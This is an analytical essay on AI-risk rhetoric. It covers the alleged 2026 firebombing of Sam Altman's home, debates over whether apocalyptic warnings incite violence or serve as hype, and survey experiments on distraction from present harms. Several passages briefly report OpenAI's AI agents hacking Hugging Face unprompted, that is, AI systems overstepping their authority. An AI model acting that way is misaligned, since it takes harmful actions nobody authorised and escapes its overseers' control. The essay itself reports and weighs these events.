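Prosecutors allege that at about 4 a.m. on 10 April Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later he reached the company's headquarters, where he allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt.

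Police found him with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document headed "Your Last Warning". In it he called for the killing of AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and admitted trying to kill Altman, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). He reasoned that if he was going to urge others to kill, "I must lead by example" (The Indian Express, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home*).

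On PauseAI's public Discord chat server, Moreno-Gama used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* describes the tone of his online writing about AI as hardening over time. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* reports that he also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with podcast hosts. The phrase alludes to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing a health-insurance executive.

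He faces eight state charges, including the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard, which carry penalties of up to life in prison. Federal prosecutors have also charged him over explosives and an unregistered firearm. He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout and who they thought might have helped him, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

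His public defender, Diamond Ward, attributes the events to a mental health crisis. At a hearing on 8 July, Ward said the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The prosecution's account of a planned attack and the defence's of illness could both be true, since someone who is psychotic can still cross the country with a manifesto and a list of targets.

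### The argument for milder language

In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Jordyn Abrams (2026) makes the fullest case that apocalyptic talk contributes to such acts. Abrams argues that some of the people who hear that AI may soon end humanity believe it. If they think the catastrophe is close, extreme acts start to look justified, because ordinary moral rules seem petty beside the survival of the species. Abrams concludes that fewer listeners would come to see such acts as justified if prominent people described the risks more soberly.

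Abrams doesn't want anyone to conceal the risks, and aims the advice mainly at company leaders. The examples of apocalyptic talk include Altman's own testimony to the Senate and Elon Musk's description of AI as a "fundamental existential risk". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, says apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even when the speaker never advocates violence (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

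dossier.today's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, published soon after the attack, makes a more philosophical version of the argument. Its central question, as the AI Daily Brief summarises it, is what moral framework allows someone who believes the threat is existential to do no more than write op-eds. Critics can also point to a 2023 *Time* article in which Yudkowsky wrote that governments enforcing a ban on advanced AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

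Even people who judge acts only by their consequences have reason to oppose killing an AI executive. The killing would leave the company, its rivals and their research in place, win the industry sympathy, and discredit everyone who campaigns peacefully. Many people would add that murder is wrong whatever the stakes. An airstrike to enforce a treaty is an act of state, subject at least in principle to law and deliberation, and proposing one does not license a private citizen to burn down a house. But the argument from consequences relies on a calculation that a desperate or deluded person may get wrong, and to that extent Abrams's worry is reasonable.

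### From belief to violence

Some listeners do believe the warnings. Before the attack, Moreno-Gama told the podcast's makers that AI would probably end the human race. It is much harder to show that this belief makes people violent, and Abrams mostly asserts that it does.

One of Abrams's own figures counts against a simple link between apocalyptic belief and violence. In a 2022 poll, nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is roughly 100 million adults, almost none of whom have attacked anyone because of that belief. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because many religious believers think God will decide when the world ends, while someone who fears AI may think that people can still prevent the disaster and that particular people are causing it.

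The historical case that best supports Abrams is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect whose leader prophesied Armageddon and whose members released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, when the group expected a police raid. Catherine Wessinger, a scholar of religion who compared Aum with other movements in *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000), found that expecting a catastrophe was not enough to explain the violence. It also mattered whether a group divided the world into good people and enemies, whether outsiders were closing in on it, and whether its own project was failing.

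Research on how influential speakers make violence seem legitimate also gives much attention to how they portray enemies. Susan Benesch, who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, studied public speech that tends to precede mass violence. Its speakers often describe another group as a mortal threat, which makes attacking that group seem like self-defence. Benesch also considers who is speaking, how frightened the audience already is, and the wider circumstances. By this standard, "superintelligence could kill us all" is less dangerous than "these named men are going to kill your children", though a speaker can easily move from the first claim to the second.

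Surveys of protesters suggest that hopelessness matters too. In 2011 Nicole Tausch and colleagues published studies of German students opposed to tuition fees, Muslims in India and Muslims in Britain. Angry people tended to favour lawful protest. Support for violent or otherwise illegitimate action was linked more closely to contempt for opponents and to a belief that the group could not achieve its aims by ordinary means. These are correlations, and supporting violence on a questionnaire is very different from committing it. Still, they suggest a danger in fatalism that people arguing about frightening language tend to overlook. Someone who hears both that extinction is near and that politics is useless has less reason to stick to politics.

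### Earlier attacks on technology

Abrams compares Moreno-Gama with Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people between 1978 and 1995. Kaczynski thought industrial society was a disaster, but his main complaint in his manifesto was that technology robs people of freedom and dignity, which is different from expecting everyone to die. Abrams also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. The dead include a landlord, a border agent and the parents of an associate, so the killings are hard to read as a campaign to stop AI.

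The environmental movement has talked of planetary catastrophe for more than half a century, so it offers a longer test. The Earth Liberation Front burned down buildings at a Colorado ski resort in 1998 and did millions of dollars of damage elsewhere, but killed nobody. Extinction Rebellion, whose name refers to mass extinction, made non-violence one of its founding principles. Evidently, some people who talk of apocalypse turn to sabotage and others to peaceful disruption, but most do neither.

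People also attack technology without expecting an apocalypse. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that the Luddites objected to machines that were disrupting their lives, and turned to violence after nobody listened. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a councillor in Indianapolis who had supported a local data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) treats the shooting as part of broader populist anger about AI. The attack on Gibson's home might well have happened even if every speaker had stopped mentioning extinction in 2023.

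### What a single case can show

Nobody can tell from Moreno-Gama's history what he would have done had he never read about extinction. He might have stayed at his part-time job in a pizzeria, or he might have become psychotic and fixated on some other enemy, as ill people have done with governments, celebrities and neighbours. If the complaint is accurate, his writings show that ideas about AI shaped his choice of target and his stated reasons, but not that those ideas made him violent.

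Looking only at attackers also exaggerates the link, because it leaves out everyone who read the same posts and did nothing. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, psychologists who study radicalisation, estimate that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. Most people who fear extinction don't have radical ideas, if that means approving of violence. In the October 2026 poll, a third of American adults, more than 80 million people, saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction. Abrams names two cases of violence connected with that fear, and an alleged threat against OpenAI's staff in November 2025 would be a third.

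The worry isn't foolish, even if attacks are rare. Suppose that one in 80 million of these people would attack someone in a given year, and that more lurid language doubled the rate, from about one attack a year to two. Statisticians couldn't reliably distinguish that increase from chance over a few years, yet the additional attack might kill someone. Apocalyptic talk may slightly raise a very small risk, and nobody has measured by how much.

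### Would softer words help?

The closest experiments tested violent metaphors. In research published in 2014, Nathan Kalmoe showed Americans political messages that differed only in whether they used mildly violent language, such as promises to "fight" for a cause. The violent language increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities and had little effect on everyone else. This gives Abrams some support, since it suggests that wording can affect a minority even when it doesn't affect the average listener. But Kalmoe measured opinions, not violent behavior, and he didn't test forecasts of extinction.

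It is also unclear how such warnings could be worded more mildly. Hubinger's estimate of a risk above 10% is already soberly worded. If Hubinger believes it, the only way to make it much less frightening is to state a lower number or keep quiet. Abrams wants talk about AI to rest on "facts and not fear", but some of the facts may be frightening. A warning does not become false because one person who hears it throws a firebomb, just as a correct report of police brutality does not become false when someone shoots a policeman.

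Speakers can change how they talk about the risk without misrepresenting how great they think it is. They can avoid describing individual engineers as murderers, say how uncertain the dates they predict are, and explain why violence would fail as well as why it is wrong. They can also tell people what lawful action is available, and Tausch's surveys give at least some reason to think this would help.

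Avoiding talk of apocalypse could also raise the risk of violence. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) argues that without organised, peaceful movements, people would act alone with nobody urging restraint. PauseAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but a 2014 study of 119 lone-actor terrorists by Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert gives part of it some independent support. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, the attacker had told family or friends that they intended to do something of the kind. A community can respond to such a warning only if the person is still talking to its members.

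### How people used the attack

Altman initially linked the attack to a recent critical profile of him, admitting in a blog post that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives", The Decoder reports. He later regretted calling the article "incendiary".

Others blamed the people who warn of extinction. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said "the Doomers" have a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" and that such ideas "do have consequences". According to NonZero Newsletter, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, drew attention to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (RealClearMarkets, 2026), a commentator wrote that the "doomers" had launched themselves down a slippery slope. A columnist for Blaze Media (2026) compared the whole programme of halting AI, in passing, to "a Molotov through Sam Altman's window, but for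 American AI". The columnist's argument against "doomerism" doesn't depend on the attack. It is the theological claim that no evil god can exist, even if people try to build one.

Some of this is fair, since people with large audiences should think about their most fragile listeners. But the attack is not evidence either way about whether engineers can control superintelligence.

It is also awkward for company leaders to call for calmer language. When Altman published a post asking everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric", Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* replied that he and other chief executives had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms, and that he had used some of those terms in the same post. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers". He viewed Lehane's remarks more favourably after reading them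 in full, noting that Lehane had acknowledged people had legitimate reasons to have questions.

Some people online cheered the attacker, and one X user called him and Mangione "heroes". The campaign groups condemned the attack at once. PauseAI said that he had posted 34 messages in about two years, held no role and attended no events, and that moderators had warned him over one ambiguous message. Stop AI, a smaller group that organises civil disobedience, said that he had joined its forum, asked "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" and stopped posting when told yes.

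In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted a colleague during a dispute in which he suggested giving up non-violence, and had then disappeared. According to a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the group went to his home, found it unlocked and empty, and alerted security at the major AI companies. Weiss-Blatt counts the episode among the warning signs that the movement radicalises people. It is also a case of activists reporting one of their own, which they could do because he had argued with them openly, whereas Moreno-Gama had gone quiet.

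## Whether warnings of doom are a form of hype

People who blame apocalyptic talk for violence assume that some listeners believe it. Other critics assume the same and ask who profits. They hear a sales pitch when a company's own staff say its product may end the world, because the staff are also saying that it is the most powerful product anyone has ever made. Their suspicion draws on research, much of it older than the AI boom, into how forecasts about a technology affect the people who build it and pay for it.

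### How promises turn into obligations

In the early 1990s the Dutch researcher Harro van Lente wanted to know why engineers and firms choose to work on one technology rather than another. One of his cases was membrane technology, the use of thin films to filter liquids and gases. The people he met at conferences were afraid of falling behind, and wanted to know what Shell was planning, what Japan was funding and how far the Californian companies had got. This differed from the usual account, in which engineers identify a problem and then solve it.

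Van Lente used such cases to work out how a promise binds people. Researchers say that a technology will do something valuable, and funders and colleagues find this credible and join in. Competitors notice and start their own programmes in case the promise is true. Each group then treats the others' efforts as proof that the field is real. The researchers now have to deliver because other people have made plans based on what they said, and firms that never cared about membranes feel they have to join. One interviewee told van Lente that membrane technology must matter if someone from a university was writing its history.

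In *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, which introduces a collection of research on the subject, Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) call expectations "generative". They mean that a forecast helps to produce the activity it describes by guiding work, making it look legitimate and attracting investment. Forecasts matter most when there is little other evidence to judge by. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) point to ventures that need continued investment before anyone has shown that the product is useful.

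Governments as well as companies promote ambitious visions of AI. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) examines the national AI strategies that China, the United States, France and Germany published between 2016 and 2020. The four governments imagined very different societies, but all of them presented a transformation by AI as certain and their own leadership as necessary. They then funded these visions with public money, which made them more likely to come true. In business, many investors tell founders to make the most ambitious pitch they can, because modest pitches lose funding rounds, according to Tech Policy Press' *Expanding hype literacy to protect democracy*.

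Van Lente studied promises, but a warning is also a forecast that calls for action. Someone who hears that superintelligence is coming and may be lethal could decide to oppose it, regulate it, or build it first and more carefully.

### The hype cycle

Expectations often exceed results, and many people describe the pattern as a hype cycle of inflated expectation, disappointment and partial recovery. Gartner, a technology consultancy, introduced the best-known version in 1995. Its curve climbs steeply to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rises gently to a "plateau of productivity". Gartner publishes charts that place current technologies on the curve, and managers consult them when deciding what to buy.

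Most people who work with new technology recognise the swing between hype and disappointment. The sociologist Nik Brown described academics and biotechnologists as being buffeted between the two "in sometimes bewildering swift succession", though he admitted that the picture might be exaggerated. AI went through "winters", when funders withdrew after researchers had promised too much.

As a model, though, the cycle has serious faults. The height of the curve has no unit, so no one can check whether a technology is at the peak or still on the way up. The curve always recovers, but many real technologies disappear. In 2013 van Lente and two colleagues compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors and found that the peaks and troughs differed a good deal. Excitement about graphene travelled between laboratories, ministries and markets instead of rising and falling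 everywhere at once. The organisers of a panel at STS Italia (2025), a conference on science and technology studies, asked for research on hypes that people abandoned and on "incremental, unhyped progress", neither of which has a place on the chart. They also asked contributors to question deterministic stories about hype cycles.

Anyone who assumes that excitement must end in a trough can dismiss every forecast about AI, hopeful or frightening, without examining it. In March 2023 Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. A reader of Gartner's hype-cycle charts might reasonably have taken that for the peak. Three and a half years later, the systems were far more capable and investors had put in hundreds of billions of dollars more.

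### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such critics feed on hype by accepting a company's claims about how powerful its product is, and they feed it by repeating those claims to people who would have distrusted them coming from the company.

In the debate about social media, for example, Shoshana Zuboff's 2019 bestseller *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* warned that platforms could steer people's behaviour. *Hype financial narratives and self-fulfilling prophecies in surveillance capitalism* (Törnberg, 2025) describes how such warnings fed a wider backlash against technology companies. But platforms also sell advertisers the ability to steer behaviour, so a critic who never asks how well it works does some of the platforms'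 marketing for them.

Vinsel also complains about neglect. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which Vinsel scolds academics who denounce the injustices of technology and then study whatever is newest, even if hardly anyone uses it yet and it has not hurt anybody.

In September and October 2026 several writers made this kind of argument about the staff of AI companies. It has three steps:

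1. A warning that AI could kill everyone presupposes that AI is, or soon will be, extraordinarily powerful.
2. People who believe in that power invest in AI companies, buy their products and give their leaders a hearing in government.
3. AI companies therefore gain from the warnings.

Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he writes that a system able to wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

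The article in Prospect focuses more on influence than on sales. It argues that boosters and doomers differ less than they seem to, since both proclaim AI's awesome power. It says Silicon Valley has long cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that warnings about those creations also flatter the men. The linguist Emily Bender complains in the article about who counts as an expert in the news, saying that journalists treat insiders with wonder but ignore critics or confine them to a "sceptics box".

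A writer for the American site Defector thinks the insiders want people to resign themselves to AI, because people who accept that it is coming stop asking whether anyone should build it and ask only how. The writer imagines bloggers who announce a two percent chance that blogs will bring the planets into alignment, then suggest that the public should pay for guardrails on blogs.

None of these writers says that the people giving the warnings are lying. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sell, "intentional or not". In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, and Defector's writer allows that the insiders may truly believe AI could kill everyone. Their argument is about what the warnings do for companies. A company can profit from warnings about a real danger, as a locksmith profits from talk of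 burglars, so the argument doesn't show that the danger is invented, though many readers will conclude that it is.

Whether the warnings are false is a separate question, and Seymour argues that they are. He says a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers speak of its "goals" because this helps them predict its behaviour, then forget they were speaking loosely and imagine the goals causing things, including the end of the world. Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) make a related objection in *Talking existential risk into being*. They doubt that arranging matter correctly can produce intelligence, and so doubt that anyone could build the machine the warnings describe.

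These points about minds may be fair, but it's less clear that they make anyone safer. A faulty thermostat can burn a house down even though it has no desires. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company's security team had the same problem whether or not the agents wanted anything. The hack also made Defector's description of current AI as "Autocorrect" hard to defend.

Taking a product's advertised power for granted is a mistake only if the product doesn't have it. The charge of criti-hype therefore depends on a judgement about the technology, though the term tends to hide that judgement. In *Blinded by the Hype*, Vinsel and Funk recommend ignoring the headlines and looking at what customers will pay for. They group AI with NFTs, the digital collectibles whose market collapsed. AI has done much better than NFTs by that test, though strong sales don't prove that superintelligence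 is near.

### Whether warnings pay

People can check the second step of the argument, that belief in AI's power brings money and influence. Two days after Coxon's posts, Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, reported what several analysts and investors thought of them. Anthropic was then preparing its initial public offering, the first sale of its shares to the public.

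The best evidence for critics who call the warnings hype comes from Mandeep Singh, who runs technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence. Singh said investors were concentrating on revenue because the AI companies had grown so fast. If models are dangerous enough to threaten humanity, businesses and governments that could once choose whether to buy AI will have to buy it to defend themselves. Of the publicity, Singh said, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow."

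Others were less impressed. Naveen Sarma of the rating agency S&P said "No" when asked whether the AI apocalypse mattered. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said that some colleagues feared the talk would backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute their holdings. Mark Malek of the broker Siebert worried more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty software update that wiped out much of the security firm CrowdStrike's market value. These are quick opinions from a few people, and there was no share price to test them against because Anthropic was not yet trading on an exchange.

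The longer record doesn't settle the question either. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, just as extinction became a mainstream subject. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, think ChatGPT caused both by exciting investors and alarming everyone else. They found no evidence that the alarm brought in the money, and they add that tobacco and energy executives typically played risks down. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter, so the paper isn't neutral, but its comparison with those industries is a good one.

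Serazio's own research gives another reason for doubt. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he found included entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials show AI organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter and helping with a eulogy. The companies that paid for them don't seem to think that warnings of doom sell subscriptions. The warnings may still impress ministers and large investors, which is roughly where Singh saw the benefit. But many people who want AI to succeed would like the warnings to stop. The commentator in Dossier thought that executives' gloom was ruining the industry's credibility, and OpenAI's policy chief attacked "the Doomers" in April.

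Earlier that month, *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, a column in The Straits Times, had suggested a subtler way for warnings to benefit a company. Studies going back to the 1940s indicate that people who admit the weaknesses of their case are more persuasive, especially with sceptical or educated audiences. By this logic, a company that admits a danger wins trust for everything else it says. The columnist's main precedent was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 because it was supposedly too dangerous. The company later released it, and the only effect was to make people more curious about OpenAI.

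The column presents Anthropic's warning about its Mythos model as more of the same hype. Anthropic had said that Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers, and had restricted it to a few vetted companies. Three months later, the attack on Hugging Face weakened that comparison by showing that AI agents could carry out serious hacking without anyone asking them to. The agents were OpenAI's, so the attack didn't confirm Anthropic's claims about Mythos, but it made the general danger much harder to dismiss as marketing.

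### The case for sincerity

Fear of thinking machines is far older than any AI company, so the companies cannot have made up the warning to sell chatbots. In the novel *Erewhon* (1872) Samuel Butler imagined machines that might supplant people, and the robots in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* wipe out humanity. The mathematician I. J. Good turned the idea into a forecast in 1965, when he argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He added that this would be welcome provided people could keep the machine under control. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, one year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic.

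But this history also helps the critics. Seymour points out that fear of catastrophe was part of the justification for founding OpenAI as a rival to Google's DeepMind. Dario Amodei, who was close to people who shared that fear, worked there before founding Anthropic. So people frightened of superintelligence set up two of the companies now racing to build it. Money, talented staff and competitors then arrived, and the founders came under pressure to deliver, which fits Van Lente's account. The fear was probably sincere all along, but it also got the companies started. It still gives their employees a reason to stay, since they can tell themselves that less careful people would otherwise do the work.

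Some of the loudest warnings come from people who gain nothing from AI companies' success. Yudkowsky and Soares work for a non-profit and want AI development stopped, which would destroy the companies' value. They do have other incentives, since they have a book to sell and donors to keep.

Others have given up a financial stake. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he resigned two months before he would have received any Anthropic stock. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably collected their shares first. Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, so he would gain from a general rise in the value of AI companies. But he has accused OpenAI by name of gambling with people's lives, which someone trying to bring about such a rise would be unlikely to do.

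### Testing the two explanations on 2026

If insiders warn mainly because it pays, one would expect them to grow louder when their companies need money, avoid mentioning defects in their own products, never ask for anything that would cost their employer much, and be calmer in private than in public. If they warn because they are afraid, one would expect them to keep warning even when it hurts them, ask for limits on their own companies, and be at least as worried in private.

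Coxon's resignation looks more like fear than hype on almost every count. His posts demanded different conditions and described colleagues as more frightened in private than in public, though we have only his word for the second point. He resigned shortly before an expected share offering, but Anthropic didn't choose the timing. Hubinger's case is harder to judge, because he gave up nothing by agreeing with Coxon, and Seymour treats his statement as having the company's approval. But saying publicly that his employer has no plan for controlling superintelligence seems unlikely to reassure its customers.

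Later that month, news broke that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October. Withholding a product can be advertising, as the GPT-2 story suggests, because people want what they are told is too powerful for them. But the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. That reason is less flattering, since businesses don't want an assistant that may not follow instructions. OpenAI also lost sales for a while, although it released a successor in November. The episode is decent evidence that someone at the company took the tests seriously. It provides little evidence about extinction risk, because an unreliable product is bad for business even if it endangers nobody.

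Anthropic's behaviour makes its sincerity harder to defend. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals carried on. One would expect people who believed that they might be about to kill everyone to keep that promise. Anthropic's defenders can reply that pausing alone would give the lead to a more reckless company. Someone who was truly afraid might believe this, but so might someone looking for an excuse. The decision shows that fear did not outweigh competition inside the company, but it doesn't show how much fear there was.

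Defector's writer claimed that alarmed insiders overwhelmingly don't want AI development halted or slowed. Counting against that claim, several heads of AI companies had joined the calls for a slowdown by the end of September. But they asked for one that would also bind their competitors, and a leading company loses less from a general slowdown than from stopping alone. The executives may want both to be safer and to stay ahead, which a joint slowdown would allow.

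Anthropic filed for its share offering on 26 October, seven weeks after Coxon's posts. If it had thought the warnings were a disaster for investors, it might have waited, so the filing fits Peck's finding that most investors didn't care. The filing isn't evidence of whether anyone at Anthropic had exaggerated. Exaggeration becomes riskier after a filing, because investors can sue a company that misleads them.

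Most of these events fit a mixture of motives. A company can hire people who already believe that AI will change everything, since they are the most eager to work there, and benefit from their warnings even if each of them is entirely honest. Proof that Coxon is honest therefore wouldn't refute Serazio, and Coxon could still be right even if Anthropic profits.

### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

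Seymour, Prospect and many others also complain that talk of extinction distracts people from damage AI is already doing. The journal *Nature* made this case in a June 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." The editors wanted serious discussion of "actual risks" instead.

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of doom distract individual readers from the harms AI is already causing. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

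In every experiment the researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

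The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If extinction talk distracts people from immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of those harms. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. The P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The researchers adjusted it upwards because they ran many tests. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

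| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they within ten years? | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they within ten years? | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
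| How significant would they be? | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How significant would they be? | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

In six of the seven comparisons, people who had read about extinction rated immediate harms slightly higher, which is the opposite of what the distraction argument would lead one to expect. Only one of those six changes is statistically significant. The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly misses significance and which defenders of the argument could fairly cite. Hoes and Gilardi looked for it again in the third experiment, where each participant rated every statement rather than one chosen at random, and it didn't reappear. The figures they give imply that the third experiment is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, and so with a small distraction effect but not one as large as 0.42.

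The question that produced the drop may also be a poor measure. People rated the impact of an existential catastrophe, if it happened, about as highly as the impact of immediate harms. Hardly anyone can believe that extinction would be no worse than biased software, so either most answers were near the top of the scale or participants took "significant" to mean something other than severe.

These results are reassuring only about the effects of a few minutes' reading. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and concludes from them that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The post does make one good point in the study's favour, which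 is that Hoes doesn't seem to have set out to vindicate people who worry about doom, since she publicised the paper with a remark about "sci-fi doom".

### Money, news and laws

The stronger version of the distraction argument is about institutions. A reader can worry about both extinction and biased software without worrying less about either. But a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two causes, a newspaper has one front page, and a legislature can debate only so many bills in a session. An experiment could therefore find no distraction among readers even if funders, editors and politicians were turning away from present harms.

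Westerstrand and colleagues think that talk of extinction could divert funds to the hypothetical dangers of a technology that doesn't exist. The grants made in 2023, when the subject first dominated the news, don't show this. That August the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its 2021 grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. Organisations doing such work might have received even more in a year without extinction headlines, but funders plainly hadn't abandoned them.

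Public attention looks similar. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google search data in which interest in AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew. Copyright may be an exception, since searches for it tended to dip slightly when searches about extinction rose. Vicsek and colleagues read three American dailies and found more about current effects than about speculative futures. None of this evidence covers September 2026, when Coxon's posts filled the news for weeks. Bender's complaint about who gets to speak is a separate issue, because articles can discuss present harms at length and still quote mostly executives.

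The best evidence that warnings of doom distract from present harms is the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. Shortly beforehand, 122 civil-society organisations wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to protest that industry voices dominated and that the summit was neglecting problems their members already faced. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, much as climate summits concentrate on warming and leave local air pollution to others. That is a reasonable defence of the agenda, but it doesn't answer the complaint about industry dominance. British politicians did hear the objection. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords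 called fears for human existence exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers.

Lawmakers in the United States mostly kept addressing present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the Bletchley summit, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes, but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. He argued that it could hold back the state's AI companies and that it left out smaller, specialised models, which might do as much damage.

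## The claim that AI cannot be stopped

People often talk about AI as if regulating it would make no difference, though the lawmakers who regulate it assume otherwise. Magalhães and Smit found that newspapers on three continents presented AI's arrival as something nobody had a choice about, and Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, expected it to evolve whatever he did. People who call AI inevitable can mean several things, and they often give evidence for one claim but draw conclusions from another.

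### Four claims in one word

A speaker who calls AI inevitable may be claiming that:

1. some AI development, such as machines that can do all office work, will happen;
2. no single person, company or country can prevent it;
3. no group of them could prevent it, even by acting together;
4. everyone should stop trying.

The first claim is a forecast of what people will do, while the third is about what they could do. A doctor may predict that a patient will still be smoking next year and still believe that the patient is able to quit. The second claim can be true when the third is false. If one fishing boat stays in harbour, it saves no fish because other boats catch them, but a fleet that agrees on a quota can save the stock.

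The fourth is advice, and it doesn't follow from the forecast. Ancient Greek philosophers knew this mistake as the "idle argument". According to the argument, if you are fated to recover from an illness, you'll recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated to die, no doctor can help, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument, because you might be fated to recover by calling a doctor.

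Even if advanced AI is certain to be built, it would be a terrible mistake to stop trying to influence when and how. Suppose everyone knew that some company would eventually build a machine that could do all office work. Governments could still influence whether this happened in 2030 or 2045, what tests the company had to run first, and who received the profits. If engineers needed ten more years to learn how to control such machines, the delay might be one of the most important things a government could achieve.

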